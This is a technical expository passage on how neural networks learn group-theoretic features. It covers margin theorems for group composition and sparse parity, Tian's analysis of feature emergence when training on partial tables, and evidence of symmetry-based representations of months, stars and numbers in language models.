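A longer word is not necessarily harder. In M₅(2), swapping two neighbouring elements introduces at most a factor of order two that commutes with everything. These factors cancel in the long word, so the word equals a³b⁴. Since b⁴ can take only four values in this group, the answer depends very little on b.

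The bounds can also be far too high. Replacing each weight u(a) with u(a²) turns any network that computes ab into one that computes a²b. On S4, ordinary matrix multiplication in every irrep takes 1 + 1 + 8 + 27 + 27 = 64 neurons, so 64 are enough for a²b, compared with 342 from the block method. Trained Hadamard networks reached 100% accuracy on the full S4 table with 64 neurons for a²b, aba and the long word.

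The trained weights mostly followed the block structure, with each neuron inside one block. On D8, some neurons for a²b mixed two different two-dimensional irreps in their weights for b and c. This can happen because the matrix entries of these two irreps at a² are the same up to sign, so the irreps can't be distinguished by the weights for a. The rule of one irrep per neuron is therefore specific to words like ab, but fusion still predicts which combinations are useful. Shutman and colleagues do not prove that training finds these combinations.

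### Parity and the choice of input code

In the sparse parity task, the input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k particular bits. The strings form the group Z₂ⁿ under bit-by-bit multiplication. Each of its 2ⁿ irreps is the product of the bits in some subset of the positions, so the correct answer is one of these irreps, or equivalently a character.

Morwani and colleagues apply their margin argument to a network whose neurons compute (u·x)ᵏ w. Here u has one entry per bit, and w has two entries, one for each possible answer. They prove that with at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons, the largest L₂,ₖ₊₁ margin is

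k! √(2/(k+1)^(k+1))

In every network with this margin, each active neuron has the following form:

- The vector u is zero on the irrelevant bits, and its k other entries all have the same absolute value, which equals the length of w.
- The vector w is a multiple of (1, −1), and its sign matches the sign of the product of the k entries of u.

The reason is similar to the one for group composition. Averaged over all inputs, a neuron increases the gap between the right and wrong answers by k! times the product of the k relevant entries of u and the difference between the two entries of w. For a fixed total length, this product is largest when its factors share the length equally.

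The resulting features are nevertheless quite different. For k = 2, the two useful combinations are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and

(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂

Each combination mixes the irreps x₁ and x₂ equally, and neither combination contains x₁x₂, the irrep the task requires, which appears only after squaring. With a one-hot code for the 2ⁿ strings, a single weight vector could have equalled x₁x₂ before any squaring. A network's features therefore depend on how the inputs are coded, even if the group and the answers stay the same.

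Morwani and colleagues tested the theorem with n = 10 and k = 4. The trained network's margin approached the maximum given by the formula, about 0.61, and its largest neurons had the predicted form.

### Training on part of the table

Most proofs about group composition average over every pair of elements, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalise to. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, asks how many pairs are enough for the same features to emerge. The analysis covers a network with one hidden layer and squared error, and divides training into three stages:

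1. The output layer fits the training pairs using the random features of the hidden layer.
2. The hidden neurons learn features independently of each other.
3. The neurons begin to interact.

Weight decay drives the move from the first stage to the second. Once the output layer fits the data, the remaining gradient for the hidden layer is roughly proportional to the weight decay. Tian trained networks of 2,048 neurons on 40% of the pairs modulo 71. With a weight decay of 0.0002, the networks generalised after a delay, while those without weight decay did not generalise.

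In the second stage, each neuron climbs an energy. To calculate it for the full table, add up the neuron's output (u(a) + v(b))² over all pairs with the same product c, subtract the mean of these totals, and take half the sum of their squares. A neuron has high energy if its output differs strongly from one answer to another. Tian proves that at every local maximum, the input weights lie in a single real irrep or conjugate pair, with an energy inversely proportional to its real dimension. (The theorem also requires v(b) = ±u(b⁻¹), which is too strict. For modular addition, changing the phase of v does not affect the energy.)

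With only some of the pairs, the contributions from different irreps no longer cancel exactly. If the pairs are a random sample, however, the error shrinks as the sample grows. Tian proves that the local maxima for d-dimensional irreps survive with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of pairs is at least a constant times

d² |G| log(|G|/δ)

For cyclic groups, where d = 1, the required fraction of the table falls as log|G|/|G|. In Tian's experiments on cyclic groups and their products, averaged over 20 random starts, a sharp boundary between memorising and generalising followed this curve.

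The factor d² matters for larger irreps. On S5, |G| log|G| is about 574, or 4% of the 14,400 pairs. Multiplying by d² gives 64% of the table for a four-dimensional irrep and more pairs than the table contains for the six-dimensional one. The theorem leaves the constant open and gives only a sufficient number of pairs, so these figures are not thresholds. But they suggest that training on part of the table favours small irreps, which may be another reason why Chughtai and colleagues never saw the six-dimensional irrep in their 50 networks.

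Even when a maximum survives, training may not reach it. Tian trained networks on 20% of the pairs modulo 127 with the Adam optimiser. Learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to Fourier features, while 0.005 led to solutions that had much higher energy but did not generalise. Both useful and memorising features can therefore be maxima for the same data.

The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. Tian proves that if all the training pairs have the same answer, the best neuron memorises one or more of them. With one-hot codes, if an element a never appears as the left factor, the training pairs provide no information about the weight u(a).

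In the third stage, the features already learned change the energy for the remaining neurons. Tian proves that, with squared activation, the new energy has local maxima only at the irreps the network has not yet learned. This resembles the training that Marchetti and colleagues analyse, in which the network learns one irrep at a time.

Shutman and colleagues trained networks on partial tables for longer words. For a²b on M₅(2), networks with 64 squared neurons trained on half the pairs reached a median accuracy of 100% on the other half over 20 runs. For aba on S4, with 70% of the pairs, the median was 98%. For a²b on D8, ReLU networks with 48 neurons and 80% of the pairs had a median of only 92%, although the best run reached 100%.

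### Approximate symmetry in language models

Language models learn from text rather than from a group's multiplication table, and the symmetries of text are only approximate. Storan and colleagues measured how well the months fit a cyclic symmetry in 17 million words of Wikipedia. A rule that depends only on how many months apart two months are explained 87% of the variance in how often their names occurred together. The first four principal components of the month embeddings matched the predicted sines and cosines with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the labels.

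*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* shows that the circle months form in word embeddings doesn't depend on the months occurring together. All co-occurrences between months were removed from the statistics of English Wikipedia before embeddings were computed for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the plot leaves out May, an ambiguous word). Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, so a month's co-occurrences with them are enough to place it on the circle.

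For the months, representation theory explained a circle that researchers had already found in language models. Its account of the night sky comes closer to a prediction. Earlier work had found that language models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere. The symmetry group here is the infinite group of rotations in three dimensions, and the counterparts of sines and cosines are waves on the sphere called spherical harmonics. The degree-1 harmonics are the three coordinates of a point, and they produce the known sphere. According to the theory, harmonics of higher degree should appear too.

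Storan and colleagues looked for these patterns in the activations of Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter language model, for 188 sky objects. The degree-1 pattern matched the true positions with a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. The degree-2 figures were 0.73 and 0.17. Five of the seven models they examined had the expected order of degrees. This is good evidence for a geometric prediction, but the theorem applies to word embeddings, and its extension to a large model's activations is an empirical assumption.

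Numbers in language models are a harder case for the prediction. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that number embeddings are sinusoidal and highly consistent across models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every model they tested. The same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. These periods reflect habits of writing in base ten, which the group structure of addition does not determine.

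Such waves do not show that a model can use the structure. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. A transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored at chance, although its period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's. The waves separated the average embeddings of numbers with different last digits, but the variation among numbers with the same digit was so large that the groups overlapped. When they replaced every number in the text with a random one drawn at the same overall frequencies, the transformer kept its waves but also fell to chance.

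Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether a model calculates with its circles. They asked the language model Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

Representation theory predicts that a network trained to add modulo 12 would use the irreps of Z₁₂, whose waves have periods 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2. Llama represents the months on a circle, but at the layer where it combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues found waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that layer's feed-forward block. The model also uses these neurons for ordinary sums.

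To test this account, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model printed either the sum, such as 14, or the sum plus 100. It never printed a month. The copied state also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. The researchers could also shift the answers to month questions by changing the waves they had identified from ordinary addition, but they had to make the waves ten times larger than normal. The symmetry of the months thus predicts how the model represents them, but not how it adds them.

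### Exact symmetry, finite groups and one-hot codes

The parts of the theory differ in how much asymmetry they tolerate. For word embeddings, a small violation of the symmetry tilts the space of each wave by an angle of roughly the size of the violation divided by the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue, so the circle of months can survive the loss of the 144 entries for pairs of months. Tian's theorem shows that the energy maxima similarly tolerate pairs missing at random. The margin proof doesn't cover missing pairs, because its certificate uses every pair.

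The Fourier analysis does not require a finite group. Storan and colleagues extend their result to compact groups, such as the rotations of a sphere, by replacing sums with integrals. But the margin theorem would require the network to contain every irrep, which is impossible for a finite network when a group has infinitely many. A sequence with two ends, such as a range of historical years, is not a group, because a shift moves some years beyond the end. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* still derives waves for this case, but their frequencies are no longer whole multiples of a basic frequency.

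The input code also only has to let the first layer produce every function on the group. A one-hot code does this, and so does a fixed template that the group permutes, as in the work on sequences of group elements, provided that all the template's Fourier coefficients are invertible. The n-bit code for parity gives the first layer only n of the 2ⁿ irreps, so the network has to build the others through its activation function.
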